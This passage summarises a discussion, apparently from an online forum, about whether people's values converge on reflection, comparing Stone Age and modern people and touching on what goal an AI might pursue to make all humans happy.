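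One participant, who wrote a post about AI goals, later became less confident that underlying human values stay the same, and now thinks that even two modern people would probably end up with different values if each worked out all the implications of their own. The same participant still suspects that Stone Age and modern people would reach the same answer if they had thousands of years to think about how an AI could make all humans happy. But that answer might be something like satisfying the preferences of all sapient beings, which altruistic aliens could also accept. Another participant doubts that people in a Stone Age group would ever arrive at the concept "sapient" unless their surroundings changed first.
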